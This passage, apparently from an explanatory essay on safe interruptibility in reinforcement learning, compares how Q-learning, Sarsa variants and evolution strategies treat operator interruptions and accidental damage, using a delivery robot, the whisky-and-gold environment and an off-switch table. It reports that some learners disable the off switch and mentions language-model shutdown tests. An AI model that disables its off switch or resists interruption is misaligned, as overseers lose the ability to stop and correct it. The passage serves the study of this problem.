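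Recent tests of how language models respond to shutdown or retraining address a different question from the theorems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications*, for example, both include the off-switch task. The theorems describe the policy that a particular update rule approaches when the learner keeps trying every action in every state. A language model in such a test has already been trained by other methods and responds to a description of the situation. Whether it disables the switch or leaves it alone is therefore not evidence for or against the theorem about Q-learning.

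### Accidental damage

A learner that ignores an operator's interruptions also ignores accidents that have the same effect. Suppose nobody stops the delivery robot on the short route, but half the time grit at the checkpoint jams its wheels and it stands still for the rest of the trip. If the program records this as the action "stop", Q-learning makes the same updates as before. It values the short route at 10, takes it every time and earns 5 on average. Over 100 trips it earns about 500, although its estimate implies 1,000 and the long route would have earned 700. More experience doesn't help, because Q-learning converges to the estimate of 10.

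Leike and colleagues built a task of this kind, the whisky and gold environment. The agent can walk straight to a gold coin, drinking a flask of whisky on the way, or go around the flask. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time afterwards. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* reports a return of 44 for going around the flask and typically about 1 for drinking. Rainbow drank the whisky, but it learned to go around when Leike and colleagues replaced its update rule with Sarsa's.

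Langlois and Everitt found the same trade-off in experiments on a smaller grid. The middle column gives the corresponding value of the delivery robot's short route, which is the same whether an operator or the grit causes the stops.

| Learner | Value of the short route | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Leaves it working | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Leaves it working | Drinks |
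| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | Disables it | Goes around |
| Evolution strategies | 5 | Disables it | Goes around |

No learner in the table gets both tasks right. Each either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, and nothing in its update rule distinguishes a supervisor's decision from damage. A small adjustment can move a learner from one group to the other. Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow quickly learns to avoid the whisky if its updates use three steps instead of one, since those updates include some of the actions it actually took. A programmer who changed this setting to speed up learning might also make the agent more likely to resist interruptions.

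Training on many rounds of the lock example would have a similar result. A Q-learner that records the replacement's actions as its own predicts as much reward after the world has overwritten its code as before, because good actions would still be available. It therefore assigns no benefit to the lock, like an agent with an "ignorant" value function.

The designer can do better by deciding which changes the program records as actions and which as events in the world. Suppose the operator stops the robot half the time, and grit jams the wheels on 40% of the remaining trips. If the program records the operator's stops as "stop" but records a jam as an attempt to continue that earned nothing, only the jams lower Q-learning's estimate of the value of continuing. The estimate is 6, and the robot takes the long route. If jams happen on only 20% of those trips, the estimate is 8, and the robot takes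 the short route.

Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only when the change depends solely on the agent's current state and the action it chooses there. It doesn't work if a supervisor intervenes because of what the policy would do in other states. The program also has to identify the cause of each change when it writes the record, and it will record an unforeseen fault under its default category. If the default is to log the action that actually occurred, as safe interruptibility requires, the learner will treat the fault as its own choice.
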